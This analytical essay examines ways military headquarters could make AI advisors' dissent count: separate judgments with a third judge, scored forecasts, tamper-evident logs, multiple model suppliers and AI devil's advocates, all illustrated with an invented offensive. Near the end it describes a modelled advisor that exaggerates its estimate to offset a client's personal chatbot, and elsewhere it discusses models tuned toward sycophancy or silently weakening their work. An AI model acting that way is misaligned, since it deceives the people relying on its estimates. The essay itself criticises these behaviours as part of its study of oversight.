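A human dissenter has to decide to speak up, but an AI advisor produces an assessment every time somebody runs it. An institution can therefore make AI dissent part of ordinary planning, instead of relying on a special channel that people are afraid to use. There are at least seven ways to do this, but only some have been tried in experiments, mostly outside the armed forces.

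An invented case helps to compare these designs. A headquarters is planning an offensive in the north of a country. The plan assumes that an allied local army will hold two bridges in the south for ten days. The intelligence staff puts the chance of this at 80 percent, and the AI advisor puts it at 35 percent.

| Design | Loss of advice it should prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments and a third judge | An officer dismisses advice that contradicts a view already formed | Tested on existing civilian data |
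| Written reasons for rejection | The staff drops the advice, or the commander brushes it aside | Tested in medicine, with mixed results |
| Scored forecasts | The commander cannot tell whether the advisor is any good | Scoring works; its effect on commanders is untested |
| Several suppliers and separate control of settings | Somebody has tuned the model to agree | Indirect |
| An AI that argues against the plan | Nobody thinks of the objection | Small experiments, with weak results |
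| Logs for inspectors and legislators | Officials bury or delete the advice | Proposal |
| Published rules on disagreement | The model keeps its disagreement to itself | In use at AI companies, untested in headquarters |

Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to make one headquarters a testbed for new kinds of AI-assisted staff. That headquarters would be a good place to try the untested designs.

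### Separate judgments and a third judge

Normally an officer forms a view, reads the AI's advice and decides whether to change their mind. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that takes that decision away from the officer. The officer and the AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides.

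Suppose the officer, the AI and the third judge are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. In 100 questions, the officer and the AI are both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and the third judge gets 80 percent of those right, or 25.6. The procedure is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. In general, if each person's accuracy is *h* and the AI's is *m*, the procedure's accuracy is *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*).

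Most of this gain disappears if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues model this by having one judge sometimes copy another. If the AI and the third judge each copy the first officer half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, accuracy falls to 82.4 percent. If the third judge always copies the first officer, it falls to 80 percent, the same as if the headquarters had asked only one judge.

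Officers who learned the same doctrine will often make the same mistakes, even if they never discuss the question. Suppose doctrine overrates partner forces, so each officer has only a 30 percent chance of judging one correctly, while the AI has a 75 percent chance. Even if the judges' mistakes are otherwise independent, the procedure gets the right answer 40.5 percent of the time, which is better than one officer but far worse than the AI. The third judge should therefore have a different background, perhaps in a civilian agency or an ally's headquarters.

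In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice. They reanalyzed ten datasets of more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. For each task, they compared people who had seen the AI's advice with simulated trios of the AI and two people who had not seen its advice. The trios were more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

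The trios did better mainly because they made more use of the AI's correct dissent. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, whereas third judges sided with it 71 percent of the time. But third judges were also worse at rejecting the AI's answer when it was wrong. They did so only 47 percent of the time, while the people it contradicted kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The trios still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. With a much less reliable advisor, the procedure could do harm.

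These third judges did not know they were settling a dispute, and no superior was hoping for a particular answer. A third judge in a headquarters would face more pressure. In the group's other study, which included geopolitical forecasts, the AI alone was more accurate than the trios in all six datasets. An institution that cared only about accuracy on such questions might follow the AI, but then no person would have approved the decision.

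The main drawback is the time the third judge must spend, since the person and the AI disagreed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. Richards and Arrington expect AI to make smaller headquarters possible, but warn that cutting too many experts would make those headquarters fragile. Such cuts would also leave fewer people to act as independent judges.

In the invented case, the intelligence officer would record an estimate of 80 percent before seeing the AI's estimate of 35 percent. Because the two estimates disagree on whether the bridges will probably hold or fall, an outside judge would examine the same evidence and decide which outcome to plan for. A headquarters could easily defeat this procedure by letting the intelligence officer see the AI's answer first, or by choosing a judge who already supports the plan.

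### Written reasons for rejecting the advice

The staff could still leave the 35 percent out of the briefing. To prevent this, a headquarters could require that the commander see any AI estimate that contradicts a main assumption of the plan, and write down the reason for rejecting it. Gerber proposed a similar rule for the findings of red teams.

The best evidence comes from *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which describes an attempt to stop American doctors from prescribing antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics do not cure. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an illness, an alert summarized the official guideline and prompted the doctor to type a reason, with no ready-made options to choose from. Colleagues could read the reason in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given"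 would appear in the record instead. Doctors could cancel the order without explanation, so following the guideline took less work than departing from it.

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that a pilot found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. A larger trial then found that inappropriate prescribing fell 7 percentage points more with the alert than without it.

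The rule may do less for AI dissent than this suggests. The alert reminded doctors of guidelines that their profession endorsed, but an AI advisor's dissent may contradict the profession's official view. A commander can then reject the dissent simply by writing that the plan follows doctrine.

Kentucky's bail reform shows that decision makers may not follow a recommendation even when it is put in front of them. In 2011 the state made a computerized risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law made release without a money bond the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overrode the default about two thirds of the time. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple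 of years the state's release rate was lower than before the reform.

Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters are thought to punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but hardly notice when a judge jails someone harmless. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, and two successive governors supported reform. Jail populations there fell sharply after the state adopted a package of reforms that included risk assessment. A commander faces a similar imbalance if superiors punish failures that followed a machine's advice but forgive those that followed the approved plan. Having the commander record reasons on a form will not change that imbalance, but a superior who reads those reasons might.

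A reason is useful if somebody can check it. In the invented case, the commander might write that the partner force's general has promised two more battalions, a promise the AI did not know about. The staff can then check whether the battalions arrive. If the commander writes only "I accept the risk", the staff have nothing to check, though they do know that the commander saw the warning.

Writing such a reason takes a few minutes. Over time, the headquarters could make the rule ineffective by adding a menu of standard reasons, having a junior officer write the reasons, or deciding that the assumption about the bridges is not a main one.

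### Scoring the forecasts

Jones and colleagues found that people learn which AI advisor to trust only when they see how each one's advice turned out. A headquarters could show this by recording each forecast and comparing it with what happened.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the bridges fall, the AI scores 0.12 and the intelligence staff 0.64. If they hold, the AI scores 0.42 and the staff 0.04.

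This method rewards honesty. If the true chance is 35 percent, an advisor that reports 35 percent would average a score of about 0.23. Reporting 50 percent to please the commander would worsen the average to 0.25, as would exaggerating the danger by reporting 20 percent. If developers trained a model on these scores instead of on its users' approval, the training would no longer reward agreement for its own sake.

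A single result proves little, because a 35 percent chance comes true about one time in three, so a staff would need to group similar forecasts. If the AI had given 40 assumptions a chance of about 35 percent each, around 14 should have held. If 24 held, its forecasts were too pessimistic and the commander could discount its warnings.

Scoring people and language models on the same questions is practical. One dataset in Berger and colleagues' earlier study contained 422 questions about world events that both people and models had answered. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. Nobody seems to have tested whether a good score makes generals more willing to accept contrary advice.

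Acting on a warning can also make it look wrong. If the commander believes the AI and sends troops to help, the bridges may hold despite the warning. The headquarters should therefore ask for two forecasts, such as a 35 percent chance that the bridges hold without help and a 75 percent chance with a battalion, and score only the one that matches what the commander did.

The staff also has to define the question before the event. "The partner force will hold" leaves room for argument if the force loses one bridge, or loses both and retakes them. A much clearer version is "The partner force will control both bridges at noon on day ten." A headquarters that wanted to avoid embarrassment could keep its questions vague, or quietly stop scoring the ones where the staff did badly, so someone outside the planning staff should choose the questions and keep the scores.

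### Several suppliers and separate control of settings

Scores come too late to judge a new model, and a supplier or user may have tuned it to agree. Buying models from several companies gives a headquarters a chance to notice such tuning. If the official model's estimate is an 80 percent chance that the bridges will hold, and the estimate from two others is 35 percent, the headquarters should find out why.

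Agreement between models may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 75 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, an answer they agree on is 90 percent likely to be right. If the second model instead copies the first model's answer half the time, that likelihood falls to 81 percent.

Different AI models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. If they picked at random from three wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models, so the models an armed force would most want to buy may be the least independent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in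 *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that armed forces that rely on common AI systems could lose the variety of thought they need to recognize deception and surprise.

People also read too much into agreement. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), used-car buyers saw advice made up of separate parts. The advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the parts agreed, but participants still found agreement reassuring. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw a panel of AIs agree felt strong pressure to go along with it. Disagreement within the panel made them less likely to follow the majority but did not necessarily make them more accurate. A headquarters that buys three models therefore needs a rule for when they disagree, such as sending the question to the third judge.

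The choice of supplier matters less if the commander's own staff writes the instructions. Earlier experiments showed how far a single sentence in a prompt can shift a model's advice. A separate office, perhaps under an inspector general, could control and test the system prompt and settings. For the bridges, it might ask the model twice whether they will hold, noting once that the commander expects them to and once that the commander doubts it. If the estimate moves from 60 percent to 35 percent, the model is responding to the commander's opinion as well as to the evidence.

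No study has tested this division of control in a headquarters. The arrangement would inconvenience planners, who often need to change a prompt quickly, but they could keep that freedom for drafting and use the protected version for formal assessments. It would fail if the office reported to the commander whose plans it was checking, or if planners could run every model and present only the most agreeable answer. Using several suppliers also offers less protection if the government puts the same pressure on all of them.

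### An AI that argues against the plan

The AI can estimate whether the bridges will hold, but only if somebody asks it to. An AI assigned to attack the plan might raise the question without being asked. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two retired officers who work at the US Army's staff college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" for this purpose.

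The Chief Skeptic would use analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations or predictions and check each piece of evidence against all of them. For the bridges, the hypotheses might be that the partner force will fight for the full ten days, make a deal with the enemy, or fight only while it has air support. A report that the force's units are at full strength fits all three, so it should change nobody's mind. A report that its soldiers have not been paid for three months is much more informative because it fits the first hypothesis badly.

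The Chief Skeptic, which is still only a proposal, would also reject phrases such as "it's likely" and insist on a probability. According to the article, stating a probability would have made the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 nearly indefensible. That seems optimistic, because managers under pressure can supply a reassuring number as easily as a reassuring phrase. Scoring forecasts for accuracy would discourage this, but only after several forecasts.

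Experiments with simpler AI devil's advocates have had modest results. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Every group received a recommendation from an AI model with a deliberate blind spot. Most groups also had a chatbot that argued against either this recommendation or the group's majority. Some chatbots only asked opening questions, while others replied to what people said.

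Groups became somewhat more accurate when a chatbot that could reply argued against the AI's recommendation. This result only just reached statistical significance and was one of several comparisons, so it may have been luck. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect, though only 40 groups were in those conditions. The Chief Skeptic is supposed to make people question themselves, but the version that seemed to help made them question a machine. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model might argue better.

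The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest. A headquarters that decided whether to keep a skeptical AI advisor based on how planners felt about it might therefore drop one that worked.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a hierarchy. They divided 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior a different preference, and had the groups choose candidates for promotion and contractors. In one condition, an AI raised a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, and one said the AI made them feel less alone. But the final decisions hardly changed, and across the experiment they matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

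In another condition, the junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This hid who was objecting, but juniors felt less safe and less influential than with no AI at all, because they watched the group ignore their arguments. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The roles were assigned at random and existed only for the experiment, and neither task had a correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the juniors' ideas were better. But it suggests that a captain's objection to a colonel can be less persuasive when it appears to come from a machine.

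A more basic problem is that real planning teams may stop consulting the AI before they make the important choices. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in which some students had access to a language model. Students used it most at the start, while analyzing the mission, and less in later steps. Those working in their own specialty often found its output redundant, and an artillery officer was much keener to use it when planning supplies or information operations. Teams also tended to settle questions by talking to one another. These findings come from surveys and usage records, and the tool was new to most students.

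Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which every team must consider the AI's output, including when comparing courses of action and when assessing risk. This would help most when the AI disagrees with experts, who are the least likely to ask for its advice. In the invented case, the intelligence officer may specialize in the partner force and see no need to consult an AI about it.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a planner at the US Forces Japan headquarters, suggests asking for several plans and looking for the weak point in each. Denzel recalls that language models kept producing neat descriptions of the headquarters' job. Each had a flaw, usually that it favored one of the headquarters' roles over the others. The planners concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles,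 each with its own mission.

Denzel's larger worry is that AI makes it easy to write a balanced, complete-looking plan that avoids the hard choices. He wants staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated option fails, in a form that others can audit later. For the offensive, a staff might present one plan that fails if the bridges fall and a slower one that keeps a brigade in reserve to defend them. The commander would then have to choose between speed and safety, and could do so without accepting that the AI was right. This is one planner's account, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

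An AI assigned to act as a skeptic takes up planners' time and patience. The headquarters can also easily neutralize it by hearing it for only five minutes, once the commander has already decided, or by telling it to be constructive. Because the skeptic objects to every plan, the headquarters should keep its arguments separate from the advisor's neutral estimate of 35 percent.

### Logs that inspectors and legislators can read

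Every design so far depends on people in the headquarters following the rules. If they do not, an outsider can find out only from a record. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, command records that track bias, and a non-digital fallback in case systems fail.

For the bridges, a useful log would record the question, the system prompt, the model version, the documents the model retrieved and its full answer, along with who opened the answer and what the commander decided. It should cover both the advice officers accepted and the advice they rejected, because an investigator needs both to tell whether they trusted the AI too much or too little. Without such a log, the US military admitted that it had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in particular strikes in Iran.

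Officials could still delete an embarrassing entry, but engineers can make this detectable. Each new entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody changes or removes an old entry, the codes will no longer match unless they also recalculate every later one. An inspector who holds a copy of the latest code can detect even that. This protects only what enters the log, which will have no record of a question an officer asks on an unofficial system.

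Nobody has shown that such logs make commanders more open to dissent, and they could have the opposite effect. A general who expects a hostile legislator to read the AI's warning may not ask for one. Storing everything also gives an enemy a valuable target. Inspectors need security clearances and the skill to read the logs, and a log is useless if nobody has the authority to open it without the commander's permission.

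### Published rules on how a model should disagree

A log records only what the model produces, so it will contain no dissent if a model has doubts about the bridges but writes the requested plan without mentioning them. Some AI companies now publish rules on how their models should handle disagreement. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to disagree openly and to decline tasks. It instructs Claude not to deliberately weaken its work while pretending otherwise, and to pursue disagreements through legitimate channels. The Model Spec instructs OpenAI's models to avoid sycophancy and to voice concerns while respecting the user's right to decide.

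Such rules can make a model's omissions informative. Suppose an armed force adopted a stricter rule that required the model to list, at the top of any plan, every major assumption it considers more likely to fail than to hold. At 35 percent, the bridges would be on the list. If they were missing, the commander could infer that the model put their chances at 50 percent or better, provided it had considered them and followed the rule. Without the rule, the commander could not infer this from their absence.

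The rules describe what a company is aiming for, and training may fall short. The companies wrote them for general use, so a specialized military version may follow different ones. A customer's own instructions can also weaken them, for example by telling the model to keep its answers short and positive. An armed force should therefore test the model itself. It could plant one false assumption in each of 50 plans and count how many the model reports, then repeat the test with the instructions its officers actually use. It should also include sound plans, because a model that objects to every plan would otherwise seem to pass.

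### Delay, weak warnings, leaks and leaders who stop asking

Most of these designs take too long for a headquarters under attack, but an offensive usually takes days or weeks to plan. The officer and the AI can assess the bridges at the same time, and the third judge needs to step in only if their disagreement would change the decision. For choices that must be made in seconds, commanders can decide beforehand which warnings will stop an action, and leave the scoring and inspection for later.

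The danger of too many warnings is harder to avoid. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes a vicious circle in which an AI that challenges people too much overloads them, their decisions get worse, and they stop wanting to use it. This is plausible because when errors are rare, most warnings can be false alarms.

Suppose that 5 of a plan's 100 assumptions are false, and that the AI flags 80 percent of the false ones and 20 percent of the true ones. Only 4 of its 23 warnings will be correct. If the staff raises the threshold so that the AI flags 60 percent of the false assumptions and 5 percent of the true ones, the commander gets about 8 warnings, of which 3 are correct. The higher threshold loses one correct warning and removes about 14 mistaken ones. The staff can put the warnings that fall below it in the log, but should still send the commander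 any that concern an assumption whose failure would be disastrous. Somebody other than the planners should set the threshold, because the planners could raise it until no warnings remained.

If the estimate leaked and the partner force learned that its ally's AI had predicted its collapse, its soldiers might leave and help bring that collapse about. That is a good reason to limit who can read the estimate while the battle lasts, but not to hide it from the commander or a cleared inspector. Legislators could regularly receive totals, such as how many AI objections commanders rejected and how often the AI turned out to be right, and read the details in a secure room.

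Leaders may also respond by not asking, or by asking a different AI. With fixed checkpoints, the assessment of the bridges arrives whether or not the commander requests it. It is harder to stop a general from consulting a personal chatbot.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an advisor whose client may also consult a personal AI. The advisor can predict what the personal AI will recommend but not whether the client will consult it. If the client trusts the personal AI as much as the advisor and the client's own prior view combined, even the best possible advice leaves an error in the client's decision proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(4 − 3*p*), where *p* is the chance that the client consults the personal AI. This error is largest when *p* is two thirds, and it is zero when the client always or never consults the personal AI, because the advisor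 can then adjust exactly for what the client will do.

The advisor in this model adjusts by exaggerating in the opposite direction. If it expected the general's chatbot to say 70 percent, it might report 20 instead of 35. In a headquarters, this would ruin the advisor's score and deceive everyone who read only the official estimate. It would be better for the general to log the chatbot's answer beside the official one, so that the staff can compare them.

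Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants skipped it. People may skip official advice for the same reason, so the 35 percent should appear on the page the commander already reads each morning, without a separate login.
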